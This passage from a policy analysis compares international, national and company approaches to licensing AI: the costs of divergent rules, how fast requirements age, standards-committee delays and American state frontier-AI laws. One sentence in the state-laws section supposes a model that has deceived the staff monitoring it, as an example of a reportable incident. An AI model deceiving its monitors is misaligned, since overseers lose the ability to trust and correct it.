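Governments called for international rules several times in the autumn of 2026, but none of the initiatives so far would create a body like the IAIO. The September declaration came closest to requiring approval before release. *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Australia joined a call by 22 countries for mandatory checks on models before launch and for independent evaluation. The declaration set no common rules for those checks and no penalties.

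The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call also doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

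On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A common baseline could become a licence requirement if national laws made it a condition of release. Guterres did not propose licences, and he has no power to impose them.

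Britain's plan is a little more specific about standards. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

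Those standards could supply the text of a future release approval, but the Compact as announced does not make approval compulsory. Its aim of keeping AI from bad actors is relevant to user licences, but it has no test for identifying them. Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, British developers could have neither an agreement nor a law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, so it is at least a better starting point for Britain than the Paris Call, which neither country signed.

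### The hospital engineer under international requirements

The existing standards would help the hospital engineer only a little. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would support her hospital's application to Anthropic. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the hospital has procedures for managing AI, but Anthropic would still want to know who had authorised the attack on the hospital's network.

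A new standard for vetted access could specify how to identify an organisation, what proof of authority it needs for each test and how its staff should protect their logins. An independent examiner could then check a hospital once, and Anthropic and OpenAI could both accept the result. If the hospital hired a foreign testing firm, the firm could use its existing certificate. But the companies would have to agree to accept these certificates or be required to by law, and OpenAI could still insist on its own liability clause.

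The International AI Organization (IAIO) proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify countries and would not examine individual users. Users' access would depend partly on where they lived, because an American developer might have to refuse customers in an uncertified country. A hospital in a poor country with a weak regulator could then lose its best defensive tool while remaining a target for extortionists everywhere. The IAIO would help such countries build up their regulators, but the hospital would depend on that help arriving quickly.

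Import rules would not stop the extortionist from downloading an open-weight model, but chip restrictions might make it harder for a developer in an uncertified country to train a stronger one that he could use next.

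## What separate and shared requirements cost, and who pays

The AI Driver's Licence post expects an international body to reduce the cost of writing the requirements. Somebody also has to pay to check who meets them, and applicants have to pay to comply. A common requirement can also harm a country that it fits badly. For example, if it demands a testing certificate that few of the country's security engineers hold, hospitals there might be unable to get a model to test their own defences.

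### A simple model

Suppose that n countries each spend F on writing requirements, and that m deployers each spend c on complying with every distinct set. If every deployer sells in every country, separate requirements cost

nF + mnc

With shared requirements, a central body spends G on the text, which is more than F because many delegations have to agree on it. Each country spends A on taking part and putting the text into its own law. Each deployer complies once, and each country loses an average of B through bad fit. The total is

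G + nA + mc + nB

Neither formula includes the cost of issuing licences, because each country would still have to check its own applicants. That cost would fall only if countries accepted one another's decisions.

The table uses invented figures, with F at $20 million, G at $60 million, A at $5 million, c at $2 million and ten deployers. The last column gives the average loss from bad fit at which shared requirements stop being cheaper.

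| Situation | Separate requirements | Shared requirements, before bad fit | Break-even bad fit per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, every deployer sells in all of them | $800m | $180m | $31m |
| 20 countries, each deployer sells in only one | $420m | $180m | $12m |
| 3 countries, every deployer sells in all of them | $120m | $95m | About $8m |
| 20 countries, 17 of which copy one of the other three | $205m | $180m | About $1m |

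With two countries, shared requirements cost $90 million even if they fit both countries perfectly, while separate ones cost $80 million. With twenty countries that would otherwise all write their own, sharing saves $620 million. Governments save $240 million of that and the ten deployers save $380 million. Companies that sell in many countries may therefore gain more than governments, although the post presents the saving as a government benefit.

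A small country can adopt American or European rules almost word for word instead of hiring its own experts or joining a central body. Copied rules can fit badly, as a central body's can, but the country can choose which ones to copy and change what does not suit it.

All these sums are small compared with the harm the requirements are meant to prevent. Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year. If a badly designed common rule delayed enough defenders to raise that cost by 0.2%, the extra $1 billion would cancel out the largest saving in the table. A common rule better than most national ones could save as much.

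Separate company requirements add costs in much the same way as separate national ones. If 5,000 hospitals each apply to two AI companies and spend $3,000 of staff and legal time on each application, the total is $30 million. A single application accepted by both companies would halve that, and the companies could agree on one without an international body.

### What banks say divergent rules cost

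Banks have dealt with divergent national rules for much longer than AI companies. In July and August 2017, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, which represents business at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, surveyed 251 compliance officers, risk managers and other senior staff at financial firms in 16 countries. On average, respondents estimated that divergent regulation cost their institution 5 to 10% of its annual revenue. IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) used this figure to estimate a worldwide cost of more than $780 billion a year.

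The sponsors wanted regulators to align their rules, and the respondents were estimating the burden of rules they probably wanted simplified. The question was also very broad. It covered direct and indirect costs when regulation is unclear and information about differing requirements is hard to find, according to IFAC's *Falta de armonización normativa* (2018), the Spanish edition of the full study. Some of the 5 to 10% is therefore the cost of vague rules, which a single country can also produce.

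A common set of rules would not remove all of the remaining costs. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that differences in how supervisors interpret or apply rules were significant or very significant. A risk manager at a Chinese bank complained that regional interpretations sometimes conflict with the global standard.

The survey is more useful for showing which institutions suffer most. Those with annual turnover below $100 million were twice as likely as larger ones to report very material costs, since a small firm has less revenue to cover a compliance team. 51% of respondents said that divergence had taken resources away from managing risk. If the same happened at an AI developer, staff who could have tested a model would instead prepare different versions of the same safety report.

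### European estimates for the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a provider of high-risk systems at most around €10,000 if the provider already followed standard business procedures. Some providers would pay a further €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business with one high-risk product up to €400,000.

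Researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker did none of the required work already. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected to the Center for Data Innovation's use of that figure. The Center had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. CEPS was defending its own work, but the correction is sound.

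The small-business figure was closer to the truth than the Commission's €10,000, which applies to a company that has already done most of the compliance work. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company without one could therefore spend about €400,000 in its first year, although later products would cost less.

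By November 2025 the European Commission was proposing to simplify the Act, so it had a reason to look for costs it could remove. But its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports no reliable calculations of what the Act cost businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. To estimate the value of harmonised standards, the shared technical texts that companies can follow to show compliance, officials surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early and received 44 responses.

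Asked about costs without such standards, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50 to 80%, and about 27% expected 20 to 50%. The others gave no figure. The Commission reported an average increase of 34%, which matches the result of counting the three groups as 80%, 65% and 35% and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Leaving those people out raises the average to about 57%. The Commission applied its 34% to annual compliance and verification costs of €200 million to €600 million, and concluded that standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year.

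This is fairly good evidence that companies value a clear shared text, but it does not measure the saving from replacing 27 national laws with one, because the Act already applied across the EU. The saving also depends on the text being ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the simplification law postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards were late. Until then, companies avoid the extra cost, but job applicants go without the protection.

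The Commission estimates much smaller savings for governments. It proposed that its AI Office should supervise many systems built on general-purpose models, which would take 55 staff instead of at least 117 across the member states. At €60,000 a year each, having 62 fewer posts would save €3.7 million a year. That salary is low for AI specialists. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at the American government's AI testing centre at about $350,000. At that rate the saving would be about $22 million, still well below the Commission's estimate of what standards save companies.

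*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the total saving for business at up to €429.5 million a year. It notes that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered its changes technical.

### What an examiner charges

A company that needs an outside assessment under the AI Act also has to pay the assessor. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what BSI, a large assessment firm, intended to charge once it had official approval to do the work. BSI is also Britain's member of ISO, so it helps write international standards.

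A company with up to ten sites would pay €6,535 to apply, even if it failed. The audit of its quality management system would cost €2,390 a day, and the review of its technical documents, data and models €4,356 a day for at least three days. With a five-day audit and a three-day review, the total would be about €31,600. Keeping the certificate would cost at least €2,720 a year. The application and the shortest technical review alone would cost €19,603, more than twice the top of the Commission's range for verification. The smallest companies get a 20% discount.

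BSI considers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, among other factors, when it sets the length of the audit, so an international standard can save a company some money even when the binding requirements come from elsewhere. But if the whole audit of the management system takes five days, it costs €11,950, far less than the €193,000 or more that CEPS expected a company to spend on building the system.

### American state laws

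American business groups cite much larger figures when they argue for one set of rules. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. He also cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank that favours free enterprise, that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the largest technology companies, says that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra revenue.

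Neither figure measures the cost of differences between states. The Colorado projection covers a single law, and if every state passed an identical one, the rules would be uniform but the total cost would be higher. The association's figure depends on how much faster AI would spread without the state laws. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, companies would save the whole cost of complying with them, not just the cost of their differences. To isolate that cost, an economist would have to compare fifty different state laws with one equally strict national law.

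### What a capable regulator costs

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had about $15 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress explains that this was $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The president asked for $27 million for 2027. Several think tanks want far more:

| Source | Proposed annual budget |
|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, for a limited centre | $26m |
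| Institute for Progress, for a fully equipped one | $84m |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m–155m, plus $155m–275m to set up |
| Third Way | At least $100m |

The last two estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* and Sexton's (2026) *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton takes the $100 million from the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of the Great American AI Act. All these organisations were arguing for a stronger centre, so they had little reason to keep their estimates low. However, the Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its AI Security Institute as a share of the national budget.

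An international standards body would relieve CAISI of only part of this cost. In the $84 million budget, developing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million before overheads, close to the invented figure of $20 million in the model. Tracking AI progress and running the tests on AI models takes $13.7 million, and that work would remain no matter who wrote the requirements. Another $10.2 million covers sharing findings, working with industry and shaping international standards. The United States would probably have to spend more on shaping those standards if they became binding.

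Smaller countries have more to gain, mainly in tests that they would otherwise have gone without. Relying on an international body does not save a country $84 million if it would never have spent that much on an AI testing centre.

### Who pays for each part

Taxpayers fund CAISI, but developers could pay instead. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from 1 January 2027, sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large frontier developers will each pay a share of the office's costs, which California's law does not require (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). If five developers split a $100 million federal budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, about a seventh of the roughly $140 million cost of one training run at the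 threshold in the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Developers would also pay for independent verification organisations, the private auditors proposed in several American bills. This spares taxpayers the expense, but Sexton warns that auditors paid by the companies they examine could become rubber stamps. A levy paid to a public office avoids this problem because developers cannot choose a more lenient examiner.

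| Cost | Who pays | What shared requirements would change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Taxpayers or, through a levy, developers; for ISO standards, also the employers of the experts who draft them | Fewer texts to write, but each country pays to take part and adopt |
| Issuing | Applicants through fees, or taxpayers | Little, unless countries accept one another's decisions |
| Complying | Developers and deployers, with small ones paying more relative to revenue | A large saving for companies in many countries, and none for a company in one |
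| Bad fit | Users and the public in the country concerned | A higher cost wherever local conditions are unusual |

Part of what a government saves by working through ISO is a cost shifted to companies. A company that lends its engineers to a drafting committee pays for work that a ministry would otherwise have to fund, and it may expect some influence over the text in return. Companies can also pass their costs on to customers through higher prices.

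### Five to twelve hours per user

Most of the cost of a user licence is the applicants' time. If 100 million people each spent five to twelve hours on the AI Driver's Licence, the total would be 500 million to 1.2 billion hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is $10 billion to $24 billion, even if the course and test are free. Any reassessment required by new models would add to this.

Having an international body write the syllabus would barely reduce that sum. The $240 million that twenty governments save in the model is at most 2.4% of it, and users save time only if they would otherwise have needed licences in several countries. The total cost depends far more on how many people need a licence than on who writes the syllabus.

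Suppose instead that only people who use models with dangerous hacking or biological capabilities needed a licence, and that there were 500,000 of them. At $50 an hour, the time they spent on the same course would be worth $125 million to $300 million. Checking their identities, employers and purposes, at $200 per applicant, would add $100 million. The narrower licence would cost less than a fortieth as much as the general licence and would include the checks that the AI Driver's Licence leaves out.

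The EU has tried something like the broader approach. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, however low the risk. The European Commission put the extra cost at up to €1,000 for each of about 222,750 companies, or €222.75 million a year, more than half of the savings it claimed for its simplification plan. The €1,000 figure was a rough guess. In the Commission's survey, 36% of respondents put their own extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, but large companies were overrepresented.

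The Commission concluded that the duty was not achieving its aim and proposed to replace it. Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors was among the groups that wanted to keep it. The final law softened the duty, but companies that use high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to people with the necessary training.

Five to twelve hours of study for the hospital engineer would cost her employer $250 to $600 in working time, which is a reasonable price for access to a model that can attack a network. But if 1,000 of her colleagues used a chatbot to draft letters, a general licence would cost the hospital another $100,000 to $240,000 in working time at $20 an hour. The hospital would protect patients' records better by spending that money on fixing the flaws she finds.

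## How quickly each source can change its requirements

The AI Driver's Licence post expects an international body to keep licence requirements up to date. Old requirements can be both too weak and too strict. They may not cover an ability that models have gained since the requirements were written, and they may make the hospital engineer study attacks that no longer work.

### The age of a rule

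Suppose that the authors of a rule rely on what they know about AI when they start drafting. Drafting and approval take d months, and the authors revise the rule every T months. The knowledge behind the rule is d months old on the day it takes effect and d + T months old just before the next version replaces it. On average, its age is

d + T/2

The company figures come from Anthropic's usage policy. The *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024. *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes from 15 September 2025, and the next changes applied from 12 November 2026, so the two earlier versions lasted about 15 and 14 months. Anthropic gave about a month's notice of both sets of changes, and the table assumes two months of drafting before each announcement.

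For an agency, the table uses the FRONTIER Act, the weakest of the three federal bills compared earlier. The bill would give officials 180 days to write the main rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary has no timetable for revising them, so the table's two-year figure is an assumption. For a statute, the table uses the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and lawmakers amended it about two years later. The ISO figures are the usual 36-month limit on drafting a standard and the five-year maximum before its first review.

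| Requirement | d (months) | T (months) | Average age (months) | In December 2026, a rule of average age would reflect knowledge from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company usage policy | 3 | 15 | 10.5 | January 2026 |
| Agency rule | 6 | 24 | 18 | June 2025 |
| Statute | 39 | 24 | 51 | September 2022 |
| ISO standard | 36 | 60 | 66 | June 2021 |

In June 2021, ChatGPT was still seventeen months away. Even the company policy would reflect knowledge from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

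The formula slightly overstates the age of requirements that take a long time to draft, because drafters can add what they learn along the way. For example, EU lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. But even if the ISO committee halved its drafting time, its standard's average age would still be four years, because the gap between revisions accounts for 30 months of that.

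Models change much faster than the requirements do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a reasoning test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That rise took eight months, less than the average age of the youngest rule in the table. The test does not measure hacking or biology, so it only illustrates the pace of change.

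Thresholds based on computing power can become outdated when developers change how they build models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. These models were plainly at the frontier, but the people who set the thresholds had not foreseen this way of building them. The FRONTIER Act would also count computing power used in later substantial modifications. According to its summary, officials could raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so Congress might have to act if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

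### Five weeks or eighteen months

Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless abuse of its models on 8 October 2026 and applied it from 12 November, five weeks later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) explains that the ban covers extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose and excludes ordinary frustration and research. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports a backlash, but Anthropic did not need its critics' consent. A committee of national delegations would probably have taken more than five weeks to decide whether to discuss the subject.

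Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, more than twice as long as it took for the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing independent verification organisations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. That period would begin only after Congress passed the bill, and Congress has been discussing AI licences since 2023.

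Governments can act sooner when they already have the power, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar emergency power. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The late European standards

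In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. In April, they had told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. In slides published by the Council of the EU, they explained that the standards were the first of their kind, that consensus took time and that many of the experts involved were new to drafting standards.

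In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). National members would still review each draft, but if the result was positive, the two bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key participants opposed the change. Their objection is understandable, since a company might have to follow a text for years while its comments were held for the next edition.

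CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, on quality management, on 30 July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, about 41 months after the Commission's request. By then, lawmakers had moved the dates when companies would need the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay in the standards as one of its reasons.

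| | Original date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, later August 2025 | One in effect; the rest unfinished |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Standards for general-purpose models | None | The Commission had not requested any |

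The standards in the last row matter most for frontier models. If the Commission requested them in January 2027 and the first took as long as EN 18286, it would take effect in June 2030.

The legislature was much quicker. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, and lawmakers adopted the final text on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. One of the changes was to a date, which is easier than writing a technical standard, but lawmakers also added new prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. If every revision took eight months and came two years after the last, the average age of the statute would fall from 51 months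 to 20.

### Why committees are slow

Some of the delay occurs because experts have to draft the text, test it and answer comments. Members also have a reason to hold out for the version that suits them. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models this as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up.

In their model, two companies each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. They cannot compromise or pay each other, so the committee has no standard until one concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the chosen proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality. W is larger than L because the winner already has products or patents that fit the standard. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as

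v = (W − L)/L

Waiting is costly because both companies go without the benefits of a standard, which they discount at a rate r. A company keeps waiting as long as the chance that its rival is about to concede is worth the cost. One with a proposal of quality q gives up at time

t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ/K(q))

Here μ is the average quality of all possible proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as q. K(q) shrinks as q rises, so a company with a better proposal waits longer. The better proposal therefore wins, but only after a delay proportional to the vested interest.

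Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and companies discount future benefits at 10% a year. The sponsor of a proposal of quality 0.5 then holds out for about 17 months if the winner gets 50% more than the loser, and for almost three years if the winner gets twice as much.

When companies have a large vested interest in their own proposals, they may do better on average if someone picks a proposal at random at the start than if they wait for the committee to agree. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral member who breaks the deadlock after a while can improve on both methods. A government can do this by setting a deadline and promising to choose if the committee fails to agree.

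The model fits licence requirements less well than it fits technical standards that let products work together. In the model, both companies would rather have either standard than none. A developer that can sell its model without a licence may prefer to have no requirement at all, and would then lose nothing from delay. However, ISO approves standards by a large majority, so a single company or country that refuses to agree cannot delay a standard forever.

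*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. It covers 2,601 proposals that the organisation's working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Those that became proposed standards took 774 days on average, while other documents, which the organisation published without endorsing, took 595 days.

Both kinds of document went through the same publication process, often in the same working group, so Simcoe could use the unendorsed ones to estimate delays from ordinary causes, such as a slow chairman or a difficult technology, and look for the extra delay that came from conflict over standards. He measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to businesses. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took.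 The private sector's share of participants rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies an extra eight months for a typical standard.

This is a correlation, and harder subjects may attract both companies and arguments. Simcoe used several methods to test for such explanations, and comparing the two kinds of document rules out many of them. The result is a problem for AI because the engineers who know most about frontier models work for the companies with the most to gain or lose. Inviting them will probably slow a committee down, but it will know less if it leaves them out.

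Standards bodies can speed up their procedures. Farrell and Simcoe note that the IEC, ISO's partner on AI standards, took 87 months on average to develop a standard in 1991. By 1999, it finished a fifth of its standards in less than three years.

### Stable goals and faster tests

Supporters of a central body can reply that a good international standard doesn't need to change often. It can state a goal, such as keeping criminals from using a model to break into hospitals, and leave the tests to an annex that experts update separately. If the experts took three months to draft each version of the annex and issued a new one every six months, the knowledge behind the current version would be six months old on average.

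An annex revised that often would be newer than Anthropic's usage policy, but the committee could not keep up the pace if its members had to reach consensus on every annex. The international body would keep the goals stable but would have to leave updating the tests to a small group of experts, an agency or the companies. Who gets the licence usually depends on the test, so whoever writes the annex sets much of the requirement.

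Another way to make rules last longer, Ball suggests, is to regulate the company instead of the model. The definition of a frontier model goes out of date as training methods change, but a company remains the same legal entity. A rule requiring a company to protect its models from theft may still be sensible ten years later, even if every technical detail has changed.

A central body could also help a country that would otherwise neglect its own rules. If a national agency takes six months to draft its rules, they are older on average than ISO's only when more than ten years pass between revisions. Gaps that long do occur. The American requirements for making medical devices dated from 1996 when ISO 13485 replaced them in February 2026. But the replacement was a 2016 edition, so it was already ten years old when it became binding in the United States. If each country has to adopt every new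 edition separately, the time this takes adds to the committee's own delay.

The post's claim is therefore wrong for a country with a competent, active regulator, though it may be right for a country without one if that country's law automatically refers to the latest edition of the standard.

### Quick changes can weaken rules

A company can loosen its requirements as quickly as it tightens them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) revised the company's policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the policy, saying it would handle that risk in other ways. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

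OpenAI attached conditions to the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. A company may also have good reasons to drop a rule that no longer protects anyone. But the clause means one careless developer could lead a more careful one to lower its safeguards, and OpenAI was able to add it without asking anyone outside the company.

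Slow procedures give some protection against this, but less than their supporters may expect. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in less than eight months, well before most of the standards were ready. Lawmakers still had to publish the proposal, debate it and vote on it.

A government could let companies tighten their rules immediately but require 90 days' notice before they loosen them. Anthropic could then restrict a model's newly discovered hacking skill the same day, but outsiders would have 90 days to object before it removed the restriction. Some security defenders would have to wait longer for companies to relax filters, so the regulator should be able to shorten the notice period when a filter is clearly blocking harmless work.

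### How long a licence should last

The requirements may be current while the licence holder's knowledge is not. The AI Driver's Licence would be permanent unless new models forced a reassessment. If holders had to retake the test every R months, they would on average have last taken it R/2 months ago. The knowledge behind their licences would have an average age of

d + T/2 + R/2

With an ISO syllabus, the delay would be 78 months if engineers took a new test every two years, and 186 months if they took it once and kept the licence for 20 years. With an agency's syllabus and a test every two years, it would be 30 months. Retesting is worth much less if nobody has updated the syllabus, since engineers may answer the same questions again.

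The post's exception for new models is sensible, but it needs a clear trigger. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026, and few people would accept a new test for every release. A better trigger would be a new kind of dangerous ability, such as the hacking skill that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. Somebody would then have to decide quickly whether an ability was new enough, and a committee that takes three years to write a standard would probably be too slow.

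A short test on whatever has changed would be fairly cheap if only specialists needed the licence. If 500,000 specialists held one and their time was worth $50 an hour, a one-hour test every two years would cost $12.5 million a year in working time. The same test would cost $1 billion a year for 100 million ordinary users whose time was worth $20 an hour.

Release approvals can go out of date too. Ball notes that developers change their models' weights almost every week. An approval tied to one exact version would expire at the next change, but a permanent one could cover a model that the regulator had never tested. This is why the FRONTIER Act's rules on what counts as a substantial modification would matter, although the Act does not require approval before release.

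For the hospital engineer, a change of job may matter more than the passage of time. She may still remember everything she learned for the test after she leaves the hospital, but she no longer has permission to attack its network. A licence tied to her employer should end on her last day, while a certificate of her skills could remain valid for a few years. Expiry would also limit the damage if an extortionist bought or stole her licence. The hospital would need a short grace period for renewals so that its engineer does not lose access to the model during an attack.

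## Whether requirements set centrally stay the same everywhere

Even if an international body kept its requirements up to date, they could still differ between countries, because each country puts them into its own law and tests its own applicants. According to the AI Driver's Licence post, such a body would make requirements more alike. How much it could help depends on how much they differ now.

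### How company policies differ

Companies' usage policies differ even on common uses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids misleading claims about democratic processes but does not mention campaigning. A candidate who used a model to help write an honest leaflet could therefore have broken OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's or Google's.

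The same three policies treat professional advice differently. OpenAI forbids tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified person to review such advice before it reached a consumer, and the business to disclose that it used AI. Google forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare unless a human supervises them. A hospital that uses a model to write advice for discharged patients would need different safeguards for each supplier.

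In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers and warned that the variety could fragment the AI supply chain. The behavioural-use licences that McDuff and colleagues compared also varied.

### Three states with almost the same law

American states have come much closer to a common text. California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the California and New York laws have the same scope, except that New York's adds a few qualifiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using one template.

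| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
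| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the state's reporting deadline as 15 days. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2028 that its model has deceived the staff monitoring it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It must tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. It will probably write one report for the earlier date and send it to all three states, making the strictest deadline the usual one.

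The state laws became similar without a central body. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's legislators amended their law to bring it closer to California's. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found a growing consensus among the state AI laws of 2023 to 2025, although David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed licensing, had complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. The American laws still differ from the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is subject to extra duties in the EU but none under the state laws in Illinois. CSIS adds that the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American laws leave out.

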